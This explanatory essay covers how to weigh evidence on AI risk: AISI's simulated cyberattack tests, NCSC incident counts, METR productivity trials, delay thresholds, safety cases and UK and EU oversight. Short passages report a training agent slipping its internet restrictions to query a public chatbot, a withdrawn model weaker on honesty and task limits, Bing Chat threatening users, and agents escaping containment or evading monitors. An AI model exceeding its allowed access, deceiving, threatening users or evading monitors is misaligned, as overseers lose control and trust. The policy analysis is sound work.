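AISI concluded only that the model in the April result could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had gained access to the network. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the simulation had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alert.

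A little detection would change the result a great deal. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, and always stop the attack when they notice. The chance that the attacker gets through all the steps unnoticed is

0.95³² = 19%

A model that succeeds 30% of the time without defenders would then succeed about 6% of the time. If defenders had a 10% chance of noticing each step, it would succeed about 1% of the time.

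Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the chance that an attack succeeds. A criminal who used the model with the 6% success rate against a hundred similar companies could expect about six successes, and would almost certainly get at least one. The low rate should therefore reassure a single company much more than it reassures a government responsible for all of them. Both calculations are simplified, because some steps are much easier to detect than others, and companies that use the same security software will tend to catch or miss the same attacks.

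The Decoder reported in May that AISI was already building tests with active defences. The later break-ins at AISI's better-defended Zero Energy network suggest that defences might not have stopped the models that beat "The Last Ones". But the break-ins are weaker evidence because of the misconfigured router and the many other differences between the two networks.

To measure the effect of defences, testers would have to run the same AI model on the same network with the defences on and off. If the success rate fell from 60% to 30%, they would need about 42 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the drop, as in the earlier calculation. The result would give a risk model an estimate of how much a company gains by defending itself, which neither network provides on its own.

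### What real attacks add

Incident reports cover conditions that simulations leave out, because the defenders and victims are real. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers were using agent software designed for security testing, with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to other models.

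The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also described the attacks as noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. This matters when interpreting "The Last Ones", because the agent faced no penalty for noise in that test, whereas noise was a real weakness of the tools criminals were using in autumn 2026.

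LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That would make November's count more than six times the monthly average for those six months. Burnham gave no totals, so the comparison doesn't show how many reports there were.

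The total number of attacks may change little even if AI-assisted attacks rise sixfold. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks of all kinds in the year to August 2026, or about 153 a month, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. As an invented example, suppose 3 of those 153 involved AI in a normal month and 20 did in November. The total would rise by about 11% if the extra 17 were new attacks, and not at all if criminals had switched to AI tools for attacks they would have made anyway.

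The count might also have risen without any change in what criminals did. The NCSC and the FBI had publicly warned about Artex, the most prominent of the new tools, and a company that knows a tool's name can look for its traces. If investigators recognised AI in 2% of reports before the warnings and 13% afterwards, the count would rise from 3 to 20 a month even if the attacks hadn't changed. It would still miss stealthy attacks, which are harder to recognise and may do the most damage.

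#### Deciding whether AI was involved

An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November shows how hard it can be to tell whether and how AI was used in an attack. Prime Minister Burnham said that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said the government was confirming it. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Downing Street would say only that the evidence suggested AI. Burnham also didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

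A risk modeller would need to know whether AI ran the whole attack, because AI that can do so could add new attackers as well as new attempts. Speed alone is weak evidence either way, since hackers have long used ordinary software to automate their work.

The harm is also hard to attribute. Officials took online welfare and pension services down as a precaution. Payments continued, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Much of the disruption the public noticed therefore came from the response to the attack. A simulation that scored only how many steps the attacker completed would not capture that disruption.

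#### When the counting changes

The NCSC's yearly figures seem inconsistent with its November warning. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* gives 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025. The number fell to 80 the following year, while AI models' hacking scores rose steeply. Someone who compared only those two totals might conclude that harm fell as AI improved.

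The totals may not be comparable, however. In April 2026 the head of the NCSC said that it was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had been fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Four a week from September to April would come to about 130, more than the 80 for the whole year, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions or counting methods. The year also ended in August, just before the NCSC saw the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

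The numbers will soon become harder to compare again. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes a planned law that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend security rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' technology. More reporting would give modellers better data in the long run, but in the year the law takes effect, the number of reported attacks could rise sharply even if attacks themselves did not increase.

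### Programmers at work

AI's effect on programmers' ordinary work should be fairly easy to measure, because programmers have no reason to hide from researchers and they work on computers. METR has tried twice. For its 2025 study, it recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, according to the programmer Simon Willison. A participant writing on domenic.me says there were 246 tasks.

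Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The study covered work between February and June 2025. The developers knew their projects very well, so they may have had less to gain from AI than newcomers would. A test of whether an AI model can write working code by itself wouldn't have predicted the result, because it doesn't measure the time a person spends giving instructions, waiting, and correcting the answer.

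METR started a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who returned from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on time.

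METR considers these figures unreliable, mostly because of who took part and which tasks they offered. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made developers less willing to work without AI.

Holding back tasks from a study can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer holds back three of the tasks where AI helps, the study will include two tasks that AI speeds up and five that it doesn't, and the measured saving will be about 14%.

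*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that, among the tasks developers did submit, AI saved about 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially. This supports METR's view that AI would probably have helped more on the missing tasks, but it can't show how much more.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, partly because participants said so. But it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It had already found that developers' own estimates of AI's effect can be quite unreliable. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

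Future uplift trials will probably have the same problem. To measure what AI adds, researchers need people who will work without it, and the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to give it up. Hong and colleagues had to block every AI tool they knew of, including the summaries in search engines, and four people in their internet group still reported using AI occasionally.

### Using the evidence in a risk model

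Each of these results should change only the part of a risk model that it measured. The laboratory trial tested whether novices complete a piece of laboratory work, so it shouldn't change the estimate for trained virologists. Even for novices, it should change the estimate less than the headline result suggests.

Suppose an official thought before the trial that mid-2025 AI either doubled novices' odds of completing the core tasks or made no difference, and considered both equally likely. If AI doubled the odds, a trial of this size would miss the effect about 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would find nothing about 95% of the time. After the negative result, the official should put the chance of a doubling at

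0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) = 40%

If the feared effect had been a tripling, the same calculation would lower the chance from 50% to about 22%. The calculation uses only the fact that the trial found no significant difference. The actual counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, would lower both results somewhat further.

For the network attack, the modeller has to split one step of the earlier extortion example in two. In that step, criminals who had got into a company had some chance of reaching its valuable data. "The Last Ones" helps estimate only the chance that an AI model can find its way to the data when nobody is watching. The modeller has to multiply this by the chance that the attacker stays unnoticed long enough, which has to be estimated from evidence about real companies. Using AISI's success rate for the whole step would in effect assume that no company has defenders.

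Incident counts are mostly useful for estimating the number of attempts. In the example above, a sixfold rise in AI-assisted reports could justify raising that estimate by about a tenth, or not at all. Until the NCSC publishes totals, a modeller would do better to widen the range for attempts than to multiply the best guess by six.

The biology and programming studies also give a reason to widen the ranges experts provide. Forecasters expected far more novices to succeed than actually did, and developers misjudged how AI affected their own work. Experts who estimate how much AI helps a criminal have even less evidence, because they can't observe the criminal's work.

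### A prediction to check later

The NCSC has already made forecasts that outsiders can compare with events. In 2025 it predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the NCSC expected AI to strengthen existing techniques rather than create new ones.

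The forecast has been right so far. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the NCSC had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. But the forecast gave no figure for the increase, so either a 5% rise or a fivefold one would fit it. The NCSC is also judging its own prediction, using data that outsiders mostly can't see.

In its next forecast, which has a clearer deadline, the NCSC expects AI cyberattacks on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Someone should decide before then what counts as an AI cyberattack, because the arguments over the Work and Pensions case could easily recur.

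Total damage would be a poor check on most risk models. The NCSC estimates that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations almost $20 billion a year. In the extortion example, AI added £15 million a year, about a thousandth of that. Nobody could detect a change that small in the national total, even if the model were exactly right.

A better prediction would be narrow and could be tested without proving that AI was involved. If AI mainly helps attackers find known weaknesses faster, a larger share of incidents should begin with flaws that already have a fix. The NCSC handled 337 incidents in the year to August 2026. Suppose 30% of them began with such a flaw. If the share rose to 45% the next year, with a similar number of incidents, chance alone would produce a rise that large less than once in 10,000 times, but it could easily produce a rise to 33%.

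The new reporting law could by itself change the mix of reported incidents, so the prediction should also compare organisations that apply fixes within days with similar ones that take months. If AI is the cause, attacks on the slow organisations should grow faster. The law would affect both groups about equally. If the gap in attacks between the groups didn't grow while AI models kept getting better at finding flaws, the modellers would have to lower their estimate of how much that skill adds to real attacks.

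## How much evidence is enough to act on

Two officials may disagree about releasing an AI model for any of three reasons. If one puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% and the other at 0.2%, they disagree about the evidence, and a better test might settle it. If both say 2%, but one would tolerate 5% and the other only 1%, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a test won't help. If they agree that the chance is between 0.2% and 5% and that the limit is 1%, they may still disagree about whether the developer must show that the risk is below the limit or the government must show that it is above.

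People often confuse these questions. Someone who says "there isn't enough evidence" could mean that the estimate is poor, that the risk looks tolerable, or that the other side has to prove its case.

Risk managers usually separate estimating a risk from deciding how much risk to accept. In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before analysts estimate the risk, and later compares the estimate with those criteria. A developer that set its limit after seeing the estimate could choose one that its product meets.

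### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their risks accumulates, which leaves governments with the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Governments that regulate early may lock in a mistake, but if they wait for more evidence, the harm may happen first. A summary by the law firm Wiggin adds that acting on limited evidence could inhibit innovation.

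Suppose a government had set an early rule requiring developers to test hacking ability with a budget of 10 million tokens, which might have seemed generous at the time. A developer could have followed the rule and missed a model's ability to complete AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, which takes at least 30 million tokens. An expiry date would have limited the damage by forcing the government to review the rule.

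A less obvious problem with waiting is that time alone doesn't produce evidence. Someone has to fund tests, give researchers access to models, and report incidents. If nobody does, a government that waits a year may know little more than it did at the start.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how likely a harm has to be before it justifies a delay. Suppose that delaying a release costs C if the model turns out to be harmless, because the developer loses sales and users lose benefits. If the model is dangerous, the delay gives the developer time to fix it and leaves everyone better off by H, which is the harm avoided minus the cost of the delay. If p is the probability that releasing the model now would cause the harm, the delay is worthwhile when

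p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + H)

For example, if a delay costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, H is £990 million, or 99 times C. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. Waiting until harm is more likely than not makes sense only when H equals C.

A much lower probability can justify acting on the harms that worry developers most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a delay cost $1 billion and prevented $200 billion of damage, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of that damage without the delay was above 0.5%.

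The rule uses the probability of harm, which is usually lower than the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. In the earlier example, a model that passed the weaker test still had a 12% chance of being capable, compared with 2% for the stronger test. If one capable model in ten caused the £1 billion of damage, the probability of harm would be 1.2% after the weaker test and 0.2% after the stronger one. With a 1% limit, the government should delay the model in the first case and release it in the second.

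### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares releasing now with delaying, but a developer can often gather more evidence before choosing. Suppose a model has a 0.5% probability of causing harm. Releasing it now has an expected cost of £5 million and delaying costs £10 million, so under the rule the developer should release it. Now suppose a quick test costs £1 million, catches 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. If the developer delays only after an alarm, the expected costs are £1 million for the test, about £0.5 million for delays and £0.5 million for harm from dangerous models that the test misses. The total is about £2 million, which is less than the expected cost of either releasing now or delaying without a test.

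Some problems with a model become apparent only when people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared when staff had limited access to a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. It probably wouldn't have found the failures if it had withheld the model and repeated the old tests.

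Governments and developers also face the same decision repeatedly. If each of 20 releases has a 0.9% chance of causing the harm, just below the 1% limit, the chance that at least one causes it is about 17%. Officials following the rule would still release all 20, because the expected damage is £180 million and delaying them all would cost £200 million. An official who finds a 17% chance of the harm unacceptable also needs a limit on the total risk.

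An irreversible release calls for more caution. If a model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer would withdraw it after a tenth of the £1 billion of damage, a delay prevents only £100 million and is worthwhile if the probability of the damage is above 10%. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, and that threshold stays at 1%. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have a high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source.

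The people who lose from a delay are often not the people it protects. A developer that would lose £10 million from a delay, and would have to pay for only 5% of £1 billion in damage, has a financial reason to delay only if the probability of harm is above 20%. For society as a whole, the threshold is 1% if only the developer loses from the delay. Others may lose too, such as patients waiting for a medicine that the model would help to find.

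Finally, officials need a probability to apply the rule, and the experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. If they run from 0.02% to 2%, some are above the limit and some are below, and officials have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt.

### Three standards of proof

| Standard | What someone has to show | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | The government shows that the model is dangerous | The developer may release it without restrictions |
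| Precaution | The developer shows that it can rule out the danger | The developer adds safeguards or waits |
| Safety case | The developer shows that the model is safe enough for a stated use | The developer may not go ahead until it has a better case |

Some politicians asked for proof of danger in 2024, when California was considering the AI safety bill SB 1047. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which members of Congress said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill and wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

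This standard protects people from rules based on guesses, and it works reasonably well when the harm is small and reversible. But it rewards ignorance, because a developer that never tests for a danger will never have proof of it. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers already advise companies not to write down dangers, since a written record can help the other side in court.

#### When developers could not rule out danger

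Developers have sometimes taken precautions voluntarily. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That December, OpenAI began planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025).

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes and also needs safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, and that statement therefore affected work inside the company.

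According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's resulting precautions included new monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

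OpenAI used the same standard for individual alerts. When its monitors indicate that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, Help Net Security reports, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff don't need proof that anything went wrong. Pausing one run for an hour does little harm, so even a small chance of a real break-in would justify it.

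Precaution is hard to apply because "cannot rule out" covers almost every risk. By the rule of three, a thousand runs without a failure still leave a failure rate of 0.3% plausible, and no finite number of runs would bring that to zero. A developer could truthfully say "cannot rule out" about both a 0.1% chance and a 40% chance. Precaution therefore needs a probability below which nobody has to act, and that threshold should be higher for more disruptive measures. A filter on biology questions might be worthwhile at a much lower probability than a two-month pause.

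### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

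A short invented case for a hacking test might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The test will not harm anyone outside the company |
| Argument | The agent can harm outsiders only through the internet. The test network has no open connection to it, and the agent cannot break out of the network |
| Evidence | A diagram of the network, an engineer's check of its settings, and 300 failed attempts by a red team to break out |

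Now suppose somebody opened a connection by mistake after the engineer's check. The 300 failed attempts are still good evidence that the agent can't break out of a closed network, but the network is no longer closed, so the argument fails however good the rest of the evidence is. Something similar happened in the Anthropic tests described earlier, where the testers told the models they had no internet access when in fact some of them did.

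If three premises are independent, and reviewers are 99% sure of each of the first two and 60% sure of the third, they should be about 59% sure that all three are true. More work on the two strong premises could raise this only to 60%, so reviewers' time is much better spent on the weakest one. A failed case means that the developer hasn't supported its claim. It doesn't prove that anyone will be hurt, because the agent may never try to use the open connection.

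Developers can make a case less fragile by adding a defence that works when another fails. If the containment in the example has a 40% chance of failing, and a monitor would stop nine out of ten agents that got out, the chance that both fail is 4%. This holds only if the failures are independent, but an agent clever enough to escape may also be better at avoiding the monitor.

AISI has been working on safety cases for AI since 2024. With outside researchers, it published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Users of the template start with risk models, identify tasks that would show the dangerous skills, and use the test results as evidence. AISI also worked with Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, on a sketch of a safety case for agents that might try to steal data from their developer. In it, a red team builds models that try to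 steal the data, to test whether the developer's controls stop them.

Both approaches depend on elicitation. In the first, a low score doesn't support the claim if the testers failed to draw out the model's hacking skills. In the second, the controls will look better than they are if the red team's models are worse at stealing than the real model could be.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases before training continues

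On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This goes further than a check before release, because an agent can do damage during training. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody had planned for.

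The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include keeping records that an agent can't alter, and stopping if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. They don't cover the use of a finished model inside the company or by customers.

OpenAI had just seen such a premise fail. After it tightened its controls in August, an agent in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and separately cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its assigned task. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough,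 but thought it would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This gives someone other than the training team a chance to object, but it gives no outsider the power to reject the case, and OpenAI still chooses the claim, writes the argument and collects the evidence.

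OpenAI then proposed a shared standard for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what governments would do.

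It would also be hard to tell when a company had reached the level. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures, because they come from its internal code. If a developer has to prove its model safe above some level of capability, but measures that capability itself, it still has a good deal of control over when the requirement applies.

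### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that scientific understanding should inform AI rules and that a government should have strong evidence of a risk before it commits to a far-reaching policy. They also wanted more research on marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. There is a good case for requiring strong evidence when a rule is expensive or hard to undo, because a government that restricts the wrong thing bears the expense and leaves the danger in place.

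Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. They give the example of Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, which sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. If the flights were independent, nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

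They also warn that an industry can use demands for evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They criticise the 2024 essay because five of its authors had company ties that it didn't disclose. Such ties justify checking an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. The essay later carried a note that some affiliations were unlisted, and the group listed its industry roles when it returned to the subject in July 2025. Companies don't always ask for delay. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules and prefers meaningful action to "policy perfection".

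The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 policies includes registering models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

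Process rules are usually cheaper, but they may also prevent less harm. Suppose a reporting rule costs £1 million and has a one in ten chance of preventing the £1 billion of damage. If the damage would otherwise happen, the rule prevents an expected £100 million of it, so the rule is worthwhile when the probability of the damage is above 1%. The threshold is the same for the £10 million delay that would certainly prevent the damage. The argument for acting on weaker evidence is much stronger for registration, which costs very little, than for the list of policies as a whole. OpenAI's proposed documentation belongs partly to both kinds, since a developer would have to write something down and stop training if it couldn't.

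Despite their dispute, the two groups agree that governments should take some action while they wait for evidence. By 2025 Bommasani's group, too, was warning that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. It asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers, all of which overlap with the 15 policies.

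People still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model. Bommasani's group proposes a plan, set in advance, that links each possible finding to an action. People who expect the dangerous result next year and people who expect it in 20 years could agree on the same plan. But the plan would also have to cover inconclusive tests, so the two sides would have to decide whether the developer may go ahead after one.

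## How governments check AI risk assessments in practice

When a developer says that its AI model is safe enough, a government needs someone else to examine the claim. British and American testers mostly examine models that developers choose to give them. EU law requires developers to assess the most serious risks themselves, and lets the European Commission check their work and fine those that don't comply.

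### Testing by agreement in the UK

UK developers write their own risk assessments, and AISI tests the models of developers that agree to testing. AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to Narayan. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explained that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments can run some national security tests because these use very sensitive knowledge.

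If a model does badly, AISI can advise the developer and warn ministers, but nobody has to act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that AISI has no statutory power, and that UK regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block them. In a January speech published in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government defended this arrangement as the best way to proceed, saying that companies had used AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

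In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was worried about claims that AISI couldn't get access to some models before release, although developers had promised it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

MPs have also had trouble questioning AISI itself. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, that AISI had not confirmed a July request until September and had then offered a date when members were away. This delayed MPs who wanted to ask how good AISI's tests are, though it doesn't show that the tests are poor.

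### The model that AISI could not test

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give the UK's AISI access, although similar US organisations had it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

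AISI wrote in a public letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had the model. The Indian Express also describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was finished. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release.

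An earlier warning came at a hearing on 8 July, when the chair of the Business and Trade Committee told Narayan that the US had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Narayan replied with a plan to depend less on other countries by securing enough of the essential technology, buying it from more suppliers and building some specialised parts at home. That might give Britain more bargaining power in five years, but it wouldn't have helped AISI test a model that September.

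In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement didn't name them all, so it doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

Gaps in access can also distort what a government concludes from the models it sees. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, 4 of them dangerous, and AISI's test classifies every model correctly. If AISI receives 15 models at random, it should find about 3 dangerous ones. If developers hold back 5 models, including all 4 dangerous ones, AISI will find none. An official who treated those 15 as a random sample would be 95% confident that no more than about 18% of models were dangerous, though the true share was 20%.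 Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to avoid a bad result. But as long as access is voluntary, AISI can't rule out this kind of bias.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's two directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance beyond human control (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They described a route to harm that begins inside AI companies, which use AI to build their next models. In the extreme case, AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

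They drew on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes the main figures:

| Company | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of research tasks in which Claude does most of the work | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |
| OpenAI: daily work by AI agents that each researcher directs, on average | About half an eight-hour working day | Almost six working days |

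Claude plays a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the work its agents did in September would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

Anthropic's 26% is the share of research tasks that Claude leads, not the resulting speedup in research. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that Claude counts as leading a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. If all tasks were equally long and done one after another, and Claude finished its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If supervising Claude took a quarter of the time people used to spend on those tasks, the speedup would fall to about 1.24 times. The true effect could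 be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because experiments may have to wait for computers.

De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that many of their statistics were the developers' own internal estimates. Outsiders have little else to use. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that leading developers don't systematically report how much research they have automated or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. It also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, consistent with AISI's account.

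AI could cause problems even if it takes over only part of research. If it writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what those models can do.

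AISI's directors said progress might slow because of shortages of computing power and training data, and because AI has difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Burnham read MPs their conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though the directors remained "highly uncertain". They wrote of existing safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

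That sentence means that evidence is lacking, not that the techniques will fail. Its consequences depend on who bears the burden of proof. A government that restricts models only on proof of danger could do nothing. If the government instead requires a safety case, it would have to stop a developer that relied on those techniques for a much more capable model until the developer had better evidence.

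The published accounts of the letter describe a pathway, its weakest links and what might interrupt it, which is a good start on a risk model. They don't estimate the probability or amount of harm, so a minister couldn't use them to decide whether a six-month delay would be justified. They show that the most helpful information would be independently checked figures on how much AI speeds up research and how many mistakes people still catch.

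AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering monitoring, openness about automated research, and risk management. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Such standards would give AISI criteria for assessing developers, though it would still need a developer's permission to carry out an assessment.

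### What MPs recommended

In November the Commons committee that covers business and science published *Guardrails for Growth*, which lists ten weaknesses in UK safeguards. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

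This criticism seems to conflict with Narayan's January answer that four other departments set danger thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both may be right, because the thresholds could cover only those weapons, not be binding on developers, or be secret, in which case developers couldn't design tests around them.

The committee also complained that no law gives the state access to models or requires developers to prove their safety claims to an independent evaluator. It wanted mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and special protection against models that nobody can recall once they are released. It asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service.

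Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This would keep the estimate of a risk separate from the decision whether to accept it, as risk managers usually do.

The Royal Statistical Society asked the AI minister to ensure that regulators can demand evidence about high-risk systems, including evidence on uncertainty. This power would be much more useful if it covered the number of runs, the failures and the elicitation method behind a score, rather than the score alone.

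### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate each model, reduce its serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's requirements apply to everyone who sells such a model in the EU.

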